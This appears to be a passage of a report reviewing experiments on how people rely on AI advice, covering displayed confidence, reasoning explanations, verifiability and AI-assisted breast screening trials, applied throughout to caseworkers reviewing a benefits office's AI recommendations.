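By working with a system, people can also learn its error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal and colleagues (2019) had participants make decisions with an AI's advice over 150 rounds. Participants gradually learned where the advice failed, and the joint performance of person and AI levelled off.

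At the 75th round, the researchers replaced the AI with a version that was right 85 percent of the time instead of 80. The teams did better if the new version made no new kinds of error, but worse than before if it did, even though the AI had improved. Their performance settled again as people got used to the new version.

The benefits office could cause the same problem by installing the updated version described earlier, which makes 38 errors on routine claims and 12 on overseas ones. Suppose a caseworker has learned to check every overseas claim and accept the routine ones. If her checks find every error, she let 18 errors through before the update and lets 38 through after it. This kind of change may be common. When Bansal and colleagues simulated updates in three high-stakes fields, training a model on more data made it more accurate overall but could introduce a surprising number of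 errors on cases the old version had got right.

Before caseworkers use a new version, the office should therefore update any figures shown on screen for similar cases and tell caseworkers which kinds of claims the system has become less reliable on.

In an experiment with 234 people, practice at finding an AI's errors made people rely on the AI less but no better at telling when to rely on it (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024, *To Err Is AI!*). Participants decided whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI. Some first worked through eight practice reviews, in which they judged whether the advice was right, corrected the words the AI had highlighted and received feedback.

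The advice was wrong on four of those eight practice reviews, and He and colleagues suspect that seeing these errors early made people underestimate the AI. Eight examples are enough to give people a bad impression, though probably too few to teach them where the AI is reliable. An office that trains caseworkers on planted errors should therefore tell them how much rarer errors are in real claims.

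### How people respond to displayed confidence

People follow an AI's stated confidence quite closely, whether or not it is a good guide. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. After answering alone, participants saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on exactly ten puzzles.

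The advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points on the eight puzzles where the label showed high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. Accuracy rose by only 2 points on the seven puzzles where the label showed high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a right one. The label was "medium" on the other five.

Fregosi and colleagues call the first group of labels well calibrated and the second miscalibrated, which is not how calibration is usually defined. A perfectly calibrated system is still wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence, and the researchers would count each of those answers as miscalibrated. The gap between 20 and 2 points therefore measures how much a label sways people, not how much an office would gain by calibrating its system.

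The two kinds of misleading label also had different effects. Fregosi and colleagues measured how often people gave up a right first answer after wrong advice, relative to how often they kept it. This ratio was 0.14 when the wrong advice came with low confidence and 0.46 when it came with high confidence, so most people kept their right answer in both cases. When people started with a wrong answer and got right advice, the ratio of keeping their answer to correcting it was 0.54 if the advice came with high confidence and 6.29 if it came with low confidence. People therefore largely ignored right advice that was labelled low confidence. A model that is underconfident on easy questions could likewise lead reviewers to discard good recommendations.

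Calibrating a model's confidence figures may make little difference to how people use them. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, had people screen 15 photographs of skin marks for cancer, with advice from a model that was right on 12. The study compared showing no confidence, the model's raw probability, a calibrated probability, and the calibrated figure worded as a frequency. The calibrated probability had no significant advantage over the raw one. The frequency wording may have helped people adjust their reliance and made them less likely to stick to their first answer.

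The raw probabilities in that experiment were already fairly good, which could explain the first result. Calibration reduced the expected calibration error from 11 points to 6 on a test of 50 images, a change that people looking at 15 photographs would be unlikely to notice. The correction would be far larger for a model whose stated confidence is 98 percent when it is right 83 percent of the time. The frequency wording had an effect even though a sentence such as "right in 8 of 10 similar cases" is very close to a similar-case record, which did no better than a plain confidence figure in the income experiment.

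In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people put in less effort when the AI was confident. People also gave its predictions too little weight overall, mainly because they overestimated how good their own information was. The researchers recommend automating the cases where the AI is confident and sending the rest to people, along with the AI's prediction.

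That division of work could suit an office if high-confidence answers on the office's own claims were reliably right. The models Nel tested were wrong on 15 to 32 percent of their answers above 90 percent confidence, and automating such answers would remove the only person who might notice the errors. Keeping a person in charge of them helps less than it seems to, because that person may make the least effort on those claims.

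### A cautious display that improved people's own calibration

A figure that understates a system's accuracy can be useful for teaching. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), published in November, 300 novices judged the probability that a white blood cell in a picture was a blast, an immature cell that is a sign of cancer when present in abnormal numbers. They first judged 100 cells, learning the correct answer after each one. They then practised with predictions from a model that was right about 94 percent of the time, and finally judged new cells without the model or any feedback.

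All participants practised with the same model, but the researchers showed its predictions in three ways. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy because its developers had trained it on human judgements. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, which matched its accuracy, so they were often close to 0 or 100 percent. The third saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

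Only the group shown the original, overcautious probabilities became better calibrated. Before the practice, participants in this group were far too confident. According to the researchers' fitted curve, and ignoring a small overall bias, about 65 percent of the cells they rated 90 percent likely to be blasts were blasts, compared with about 77 percent afterwards. Accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points in all three groups, with no clear difference between them, so this group had mostly learned to be less certain rather than to recognise the cells better.

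This is compatible with the puzzle experiment because the two studies measured different things. Fregosi and colleagues measured decisions people made while they could see the AI's advice, and found that an underconfident AI led people to reject good advice. The blood-cell study tested people after the AI was removed. An office could reasonably use a cautious display to train new caseworkers and an accurate one for real claims.

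The same study cites an experiment by Li and colleagues (2025) in which working with an AI moved people's confidence in themselves towards the AI's average confidence. This worsened the calibration of the overconfident majority. People may adopt a system's general level of confidence without learning which cases deserve it. If so, a model that states 98 percent confidence on nearly everything would tend to make its reviewers overconfident in themselves, and would give them little help in telling which of its answers to trust.

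### Wrong advice and the willingness to say "I don't know"

Many of these experiments force participants to choose an answer, but a caseworker can say that she cannot tell and ask for more evidence. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people who could always decline to answer.

Each participant got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose questions that the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always answered wrongly. In the first four experiments, participants with access to the AI could request its answer to each question. In the fifth (Study 4), the answer appeared automatically. In the rows marked "yes", participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a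 wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Study | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | no | 36% | 6% | | |
| 1b | no | 44% | 3% | | |
| 2 | no | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | no | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | no | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
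| 4 | yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In every comparison, access to the AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers. It also made people much more confident. In Study 2, which asked about confidence, when no money was at stake, people working alone gave an average rating of 30 out of 100. Those with access to the AI gave an average of 76, although they were right about a third as often as the people working alone.

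Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants had no way of knowing that, since they saw neither a record of how the AI performed on such questions nor any stated confidence. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, frequently answered all but one of the questions correctly, so it was not foolish to expect an AI to know the colour of a team's uniform in a well-known film. The experiments show that following the advice hurt participants' results, but not that following it was unreasonable.

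The fall in correct answers is more worrying, because some people who would have been right on their own must have given the AI's wrong answer. If people had used the AI only to fill gaps in their knowledge, they would have given about as many correct answers as those without it. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers would disappear to the same extent if the AI were usually right.

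These results seem to conflict with those of Agarwal and colleagues, whose participants gave the AI too little weight, and with those from the logic puzzles, where most people who started with the right answer kept it. Possibly this is because few people have any opinion about the colour of an animated turtle, so they had nothing to compare the advice with. Another possible reason is that the puzzle participants had committed to an answer before seeing the advice. This would be a reason for an office to have caseworkers record their own view before they see the recommendation, and to include "cannot tell from the file" among the choices.

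### Whether higher stakes make people more careful

In Study 3, the film participants were somewhat more careful when every question came with a reminder of the payment rule. On average, they requested the AI's answer 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3, and answered 16 percent of questions correctly instead of 11 percent. But people with the AI still declined to answer far too rarely. Under the payment rule, the average participant in Study 4 would have lost about 4 cents over the six questions without the AI and about 39 cents with it, which is not trivial compared with the base payment of 30 pence.

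Johnson's experiment produced the opposite effect. His participants diagnosed an invented bone disease in pictures of computer-generated creatures, first alone and then with advice that was right on 28 of the 40 pictures. For one group, the disease was mild and participants earned a £1.50 bonus if they reached 75 percent accuracy. For the other, it was life-threatening and participants could lose some or all of a £4.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 90 percent.

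People in the high-stakes group took longer to decide when they had the AI's advice, but they were no more accurate and accepted more of its wrong advice. Johnson suggests that they found it hard to check their own judgement and deferred to the AI under pressure. The bonus may have contributed, because people who need 90 percent on a difficult task may turn to any available help.

The paper also claims that, under high stakes, people deferred to wrong advice more as they took longer, but its estimates show only that extra time stopped helping, with no measurable harm. In the low-stakes group, each standard deviation of extra time was associated with about 3.1 times the odds of keeping a right answer. High stakes multiplied that factor by 0.32, which brings it to almost exactly 1.

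Johnson's study had only 52 participants, so its result needs repeating. An earlier paper with the same main title, *Raising the Stakes* (2024), found the opposite, that performance pressure improves AI-assisted decisions. The choices participants had may explain part of the disagreement. Most of the film participants could avoid the AI's answer by not asking for it, and all of them could decline to answer without penalty. Johnson's participants saw the advice every time and had to choose a diagnosis. A caseworker who has to grant or refuse every claim by the end of the day is in a similar position to Johnson's participants, so the office should not assume that the threat of an eviction will make her review more accurate.

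### Lay participants and error rates chosen by the experimenter

The people in these experiments differ from professional reviewers. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, and seven used a simulated AI. A caseworker with ten years' experience is more likely to have her own opinion than someone guessing at film trivia. That could protect her from wrong advice, but it could also make her reject right advice if she overrates her own information, as the fact-checkers did. The review also found no reliable way to make people's reliance on AI more appropriate. Seven studies reported that their intervention did so, five reported that it made reliance less appropriate, and six reported no explicit effect.

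The AI's error rate also varied widely. It was about 6 percent for blood cells, 20 percent for incomes, 30 percent for the invented disease, 50 percent for the logic puzzles and nearly 100 percent for the films. The benefits system is wrong on 2 percent of routine claims. At that rate, a 40-case session would contain fewer than one error on average, and about 45 percent of participants would see none. Researchers therefore have to add errors. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), for example, participants worked with mock AI outputs, and 10 of the 30 cases came from two groups on which the AI did much worse than average.

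Frequent AI errors in an experiment make over-reliance measurable but may also change it. Someone who sees a wrong answer on every second puzzle has good reason to stay alert, whereas a caseworker may go for days without seeing one. Over-reliance on routine claims could therefore be higher in an office than in the laboratory, though none of these experiments measured it at such a low error rate.

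Participants in the income experiment also got more feedback than a caseworker would. They learned after every decision whether they had been right, so they could discover when the displayed figures were worth following. Learning an error boundary requires the same kind of feedback. A caseworker would learn more slowly and could learn the wrong boundary, because most of the errors she hears about are refusals that someone appealed.

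## Experiments on people shown an AI's reasoning

A caseworker could read the five steps listed under the woman's refusal as a record of how the system reached its answer, or as an argument to check against the file. In experiments, people are poor at working out what the model did from such a text. Whether they catch a wrong answer depends heavily on how easily the text lets them check it.

### Whether readers can tell which steps matter

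In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which earlier steps in a reasoning chain a later step depends on. They used 30 chains that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for 15 simple arithmetic problems, all of which the models had solved. To find the dependencies, they deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model rewrite the later sentence with randomness switched off. If the new sentence had a clearly different meaning, the original had depended on the deleted one.

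Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions. For each, they read a chain up to a target sentence and chose which of four earlier sentences would change the target if it were missing. Only one would, so guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time. Participants also saw how the changed target would begin. They were right 29 percent of the time on average, and the best participant was right 48 percent of the time. Neither spending longer on a question nor having more experience with AI made a measurable difference.

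Groups did little better. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, and that answer was right on 10 of them, or 40 percent (the paper's abstract gives 42). This result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 21 to 61 percent, so the group's answer may be no more reliable than a guess.

One of the questions shows why the task is so hard. A man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." A reader would probably pick the earlier sentence that gives the distance, but deleting it made no difference, presumably because the model could still find the distance in the problem itself. Deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" made the model write a different sentence instead of the target.

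The example also shows a limit of the test, because a different next sentence may still lead to the same total. People who fail the test may therefore still be able to judge whether an argument is valid. Participants were right 38 percent of the time on DeepSeek-R1's chains and 21 percent on Qwen's, which is below chance. So a caseworker can't tell just by reading whether the system's refusal depended on the pension step.

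### Finding planted errors in six formats

The format of the reasoning may affect how well people find mistakes in it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 answer arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats. They kept only the problems it got right in every format, then inserted a single error in some of the texts. Fifty people, recruited in university classes, judged whether each text contained an error and, if so, in which step.

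| Format | Preferred by | False alarms on correct texts | Planted errors located | Ease of understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.66 |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.12 |
| One chain, with its agreement with other runs | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.61 |
| Plan first, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.62 |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.28 |
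| General template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.08 |

If only correctly located errors count as hits, a reader's objection has a likelihood ratio of about 12 for plain step-by-step text and 3 for the plan-first format.

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer formats that help them less. The evidence for a difference in preference is weak, since 26 and 22 percent correspond to only 13 and 11 people, and participants found the plain text easiest to understand. The false-alarm rates are consistent with 2 in 26 and 5 in 26, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

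The gap in locating errors is too large to come from chance in which participants saw which text, but it could come from which errors the researchers planted. They planted none in the factual problems for these two formats, so each percentage depends on only six errors, and the six in the plain text may have been easier to spot. Participants also knew to look for errors, whereas a caseworker with a full queue may not be looking for them. An office has some reason to choose plain numbered steps over a plan with headings, but it should test the choice on its own staff.

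The participants also often disagreed about which step led most directly to the answer. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was between 0.11 and 0.37, depending on the format.

### Explanations compared with probabilities

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that compared explanations with other kinds of help. All the participants were science and engineering students who earned money for each right answer.

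In the first experiment, 27 students chose the missing panel in visual patterns. They answered alone, then could revise their answer after seeing the AI's and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heat map of the parts of the image that had most influenced a specialised model. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0 to 49.8 percent but hardly changed confidence, which went from 3.66 to 3.61 out of 5. Seeing the explanation raised confidence to 3.81 but did not improve accuracy, which was then 48.8 percent.

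The explanations didn't help people notice the AI's mistakes either. When the AI was wrong and had contradicted the participant's first answer, participants were right about a third of the time both before and after seeing the explanation. With only 27 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect.

The second experiment gave similar puzzles to 100 students in five groups of 20. One group worked alone. The other four saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heat map, or the probability that the model gave each option. The third experiment gave 80 students, again in groups of 20, logic questions from the American law school admission test. In both experiments, the researchers chose ten questions, six of which the AI answered correctly.

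The table covers the groups for which the paper states both rates. "Corrected" means that a participant rejected a wrong answer and chose the right one, which the researchers call error recovery.

| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | AI's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
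| Law-school questions | Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Law-school questions | AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Law-school questions | Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Law-school questions | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, every group with AI help did far better than the students working alone, who got 24.6 percent right. No kind of help was clearly better than another, and copying the AI every time would have earned 60 percent. The results are weak evidence for showing probabilities. Probabilities seemed better than explanations for correcting errors, but the differences between the groups were not significant (p = .055), and the two groups saw answers from different models, on puzzles chosen separately for each model.

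The AI's explanations helped much more on the law-school questions. Students who saw them were the only group to beat the AI's accuracy of 60 percent, and they were more accurate than the other three groups by a margin too large to attribute to chance. They still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

The explanation group's lead in correcting errors is less certain than the paper suggests. The paper reports the same test statistic for error recovery as for accuracy, and one of the two is probably a mistake. The percentages imply that the explanation group corrected 38 of 80 wrong answers, and the other three groups 22, 29 and 28. A simple test that treats the answers as independent gives a p-value of about .07. About two thirds of the explanation group's 24-point lead in accuracy over students who saw only the AI's answer came from following the AI more often when it was right.

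The probabilities did not improve accuracy on these questions. One likely reason is that ChatGPT-5, which supplied them, often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems better than visual ones, because a reader of the puzzle explanations has to translate words back into shapes. Another possible reason is that the prompts differed. They asked the model to explain its best choice for the puzzles, but for the law-school questions they asked for a sentence or two about every answer, so a student could compare the case for the AI's choice with the case for its rivals. The experiments also used different models, and neither was designed to separate these causes. A benefits office could easily try explaining every option by having the system write the best argument for granting each claim beside the best argument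 for refusing it.

### Reasoning that outweighs what the reviewer knows

A caseworker sometimes has information that the system lacks. Suppose a woman said in an interview that her foreign pension has stopped, but her file doesn't record this. The caseworker should then give the recommendation less weight, even if its arithmetic is sound.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, created this situation in a preregistered experiment with 752 people, who acted as hiring managers. Participants studied ten past decisions and then judged 40 candidates, first alone and then again after a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the first 20 candidates, both the person and the AI had ratings of education and experience. For the other 20, the person also had a rating of personality fit, which had more weight than either of the others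 in the formula that determined the right answer. The researchers told participants that the AI did not have this rating.

| Reasoning shown | Agreed with the AI, same information | Agreed with the AI, person knew more | Rise in accuracy with the extra rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Short | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Long | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

People who saw the AI's reasoning agreed with the AI more often, even when they knew that it lacked the most important fact. They also gained less from having that fact themselves. Both differences are statistically significant for the short and long versions of the reasoning.

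The title's claim that reasoning crowds out human knowledge is slightly stronger than these figures support. The last column compares each group with its own accuracy on the first 20 candidates. According to the paper, reasoning had modestly improved accuracy on those candidates, because people were right to rely on the AI when it knew as much as they did. The groups that saw reasoning therefore started with higher accuracy, which may explain part of their smaller rise. The increase in agreement isn't affected by this difference in starting accuracy, and agreeing more with the AI is harder to justify when the person knows more than it does.

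Participants had recorded their own decision before seeing the recommendation, so this precaution doesn't fully protect people from persuasive reasoning. The length of the text made no clear difference. The long version contained three lines of argument, but all three ended in the AI's recommendation, so it gave readers no more reason to doubt than the short version did. Some AI overseers, by contrast, rejected correct recommendations more often when the accounts were longer, so an office can't use a model to predict how its staff will respond.

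### Whether people act on a contradiction

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, come closest to testing a case like the woman's two income figures. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers, along with responses from an invented AI called Theta. Theta's answers varied in whether they were right, included an explanation, and linked to sources. The explanations were written to support a given answer and were not the reasoning that led to it.

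When answers came without links, adding an explanation raised people's agreement with right answers from 67 to 78 percent and with wrong ones from 78 to 83 percent. People agreed more with wrong answers because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they saw links without an explanation. The links raised agreement with right answers from 67 to 73 percent and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78 to 68 percent.

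Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. Some readers evidently notice a contradiction and act on it, since people accepted these wrong answers less often than wrong answers with a consistent explanation, and less often than wrong answers with no explanation.

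The researchers did not plant the contradictions, so they were comparing different questions. People may have doubted the claim about Brazil for other reasons, and three questions are too few to rule this out. The texts were also under 180 words and needed no special knowledge, so a contradiction was easier to find than it would be in a 60-step chain.

None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show how often a contradiction would lead people to reject a right answer. This is a bigger gap for a reviewer, and a benefits office would also need to know how often that happens.

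### When checking is cheaper than solving

These results look inconsistent. Explanations helped with law-school questions, did nothing for visual puzzles and made people too trusting in the hiring task. One proposed reason for the differences is that an explanation helps when checking it takes much less effort than solving the problem.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against what they stand to gain. The idea can be written with the earlier rule that a check is worthwhile when p × L, the chance of an error times its cost, exceeds the cost of the check. Without an explanation, a person can only check by solving the problem herself. A good explanation lets her check for less, so it changes what she does only if

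cost of checking the explanation < p × L < cost of solving the problem

If p × L is above this range, she would have solved the problem anyway, and if it is below, even the cheaper check isn't worth her time. Both p and L are her own estimates, so if she thinks the AI is never wrong, she won't check anything.

The researchers tested this in five experiments with 731 people, using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its path, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. The highlighted path reduced over-reliance on large mazes, where finding the exit without help is tedious but following a line is easy. It did not measurably reduce over-reliance on small or medium mazes. The researchers had expected an effect on medium mazes too, so the theory predicts the direction of the effect better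 than the point at which explanations start to help.

When the AI gave the same path as a list of words ("left, up, right"), which was harder to follow, people relied on wrong answers about as much as with no explanation. A small follow-up on large mazes made errors obvious by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit. If each participant saw three wrong exits, as in the first experiment on large mazes, that makes 45 cases without a mistake. Treating these cases as independent gives an upper limit of about 6 percent on the rate of accepting wrong exits.

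People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correctly solved maze earned 50 cents instead of one cent. But in the experiment with the invented bone disease, higher stakes made people accept more wrong advice. This may be because the maze participants could check an answer reliably if they put in more effort, whereas looking longer at a picture of a strange creature may not settle the diagnosis.

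Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, make the stronger claim that when people make decisions with AI advice, an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. They measure success by complementary performance, which means that the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

Researchers sorted 29 earlier comparisons by whether the AI's explanation let people verify its answer. In all five where it did, including tasks with mazes and trivia questions, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. The same was true in three of the other 24, but people in those three did as well when shown only the AI's answer and its confidence. Most of the 24 used explanations that list or highlight the features that influenced the AI, such as the words in a hotel review that made it look fake. Such explanations may describe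 the model accurately and still leave a reader unable to tell whether the review is fake.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies after the results were known. Whether an explanation "allows verification" is also partly a judgement, and they describe it as a matter of degree.

Results from the law-school questions contradict the simple version of the theory. Fok and Weld classified one of the 24 comparisons, an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with logic questions from the same kind of exam, as not allowing verification. Vasconcelos and colleagues likewise say that checking an explanation for a reading question takes about as much work as answering the question. Yet in the newer experiment, students who saw the AI's explanations were much more accurate than the AI itself, and more accurate than they were with probabilities.

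Another part of Fok and Weld's paper may explain this. They imagine a maze with three exits and ask which has the shortest route. They predict that showing only the path to the AI's chosen exit would hardly help, because a person would still have to find the other two paths. Showing the shortest path to each exit would let the person compare them. The comments on the law-school questions similarly covered every answer. An explanation's usefulness may therefore depend on whether it includes what the reader needs to compare the options, and the type of task doesn't determine whether it does.

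The other experiments fit the theory better. In the hiring task, the right answer came from a hidden formula, so people could not verify the AI's argument by reading it, and the reasoning mainly persuaded them. A written account of a visual pattern is hard to check, like a list of directions through a maze. A contradiction between two population figures is easy to find, and people acted on it. However, these results were not predicted from the theory in advance, and it is easy to say that a check takes little effort after it has worked.

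### Putting the evidence within reach

An office can also make checking easier by putting the documents next to the recommendation. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people assessed an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. Half the verdicts were wrong. Everyone could click to open two evidence documents on the same screen. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only a restatement of the verdict and its certainty. Participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

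| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |
| None | 73% | 36% | 83% |

People used right verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones, and the kind of explanation made no significant difference. The account based on the effort of checking would predict this, because the evidence was already easy to check in every group. But every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show that having them was the reason. Choosing "more research" also had no consequences for participants, which made it easier to reject a verdict than it would be in an office.

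Almost two thirds of the participants opened both documents for every claim. In the experiment with the invented AI Theta, people clicked on a link in 22 to 28 percent of the cases that had links. Those links led to outside websites, and the extra effort of opening them may explain the gap, but the instructions and the task also differed.

The last column of the table matters most to a benefits office. People who saw a written explanation were much less likely to open all the evidence, so the explanation replaced some of the checking. Warren and colleagues did not find that this led people to use more wrong verdicts, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate increase. If answers are treated as independent, the figures for verdict explanations and no explanation are compatible with a rise of up to about 12 points.

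If the system has misread a pension statement, a fluent explanation could do harm by making the caseworker less likely to open the statement. The office could reduce this risk by showing the relevant line of the statement beside the step that uses it, much as the highlighted path let people see where the AI had gone through a wall.

That would make it easy to find a false premise but not to confirm a recommendation. A valid path through a maze proves that the exit is right, but even if every figure matches its document, another document may have been omitted. Finding a false premise wouldn't show whether the claim is true either. Fok and Weld point out that a person who notices a wrong explanation still has to solve the problem from scratch, because the AI's answer may be right anyway.

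## Evidence from deployed systems and the rules for reviewing them

Radiologists in European breast screening have used AI scores on several hundred thousand scans, and researchers in Sweden then followed the women there for two years. These studies show how well a score can direct reviewers' attention in ordinary work, where cancer is rare.

### Breast screening in Sweden

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, although fewer than one in 100 of the women screened has breast cancer and many countries are short of radiologists. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether an AI's risk score could show which scans need a second reader.

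Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. The software, Transpara 1.7.0, scores each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist reads the examinations that score 1 to 9, and two read those that score 10. Radiologists can see the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the software also marks suspicious spots, which radiologists see only after a first look at the unmarked images.

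After a radiographer took the images, a computer randomly assigned each examination to this procedure or to the usual two readers without AI. The women and the radiographers did not know which group an examination was in. The radiologists knew, but they rolled a die before each session to decide which group's examinations to read.

The table gives the interim results for the 39,690 examinations in the AI group that received a score.

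| AI score | Readers | Examinations | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | one | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8 or 9 | one | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

The 7 percent of examinations with the top score contained 85 percent of the cancers that radiologists found. The researchers in effect applied the rule that a check is worth doing only where the chance of a problem is high enough. But the table can't show how many cancers the radiologists missed at low scores, where they had less reason to look hard and no second reader. To find out, the researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, before the next round or within two years.

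*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the screening results for all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the follow-up, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers in each group.

| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
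|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings. They recalled 83 more women, but 76 more of the recalled women had cancer, so the number of false alarms hardly changed (772 with AI, 765 without).

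The result for interval cancers is weaker. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI procedure if it caused at most 20 percent more interval cancers. The observed rate was 12 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The trial therefore met its target, but it did not establish that AI reduces missed cancers, because the interval includes an increase. Lund University nevertheless announced the results under the heading "Fewer missed cancer cases".

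The higher sensitivity doesn't settle this either. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus interval cancers, so it rises whenever screening finds more, even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance could explain part of the gap. A later screening would probably have found some of the extra cancers, and others might be cases of overdiagnosis, meaning cancers that would never have caused harm. As José Daniel Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of medical studies, none of the three MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

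The trial also tested the score and the marks together, so it can't separate their effects. It can't show how the radiologists would have done with one reader and no AI either. The radiologists worked at a single centre with one make of scanner, and 14 of the 16 had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. A hospital with other equipment or less experienced staff would be outside the reliability envelope that MASAI supports. The distribution of scores can also vary between places. The developer had calibrated the scores so that about a tenth of examinations would receive a 10, but in the trial only 7 percent did.

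### Warnings after a first decision in Germany

The German study PRAIM was larger, with 461,818 women at 12 sites, and used AI differently. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, explain that two radiologists still read every examination. The software, made by Vara, put a "normal" tag on the 57 percent of examinations that looked clearest. It also picked out the most suspicious 1.5 percent, but alerted the radiologist only if she had judged the examination unsuspicious. The alert showed her where to look and prompted her to reconsider. She therefore gave her own answer before she saw the alert, as participants do in many of the experiments on reliance.

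In the AI group the warning appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, which is probably too strong, because the second radiologist might have spotted some of them. They don't yet know how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings were correct.

Radiologists also overruled the "normal" tag. Among 154,891 examinations with the tag, they recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers. They spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged examination, compared with 30 seconds on one with neither a tag nor a warning. The tag is meant to save time on easy cases, but spending less time also makes a wrong tag harder to catch. PRAIM has no data on interval cancers yet.

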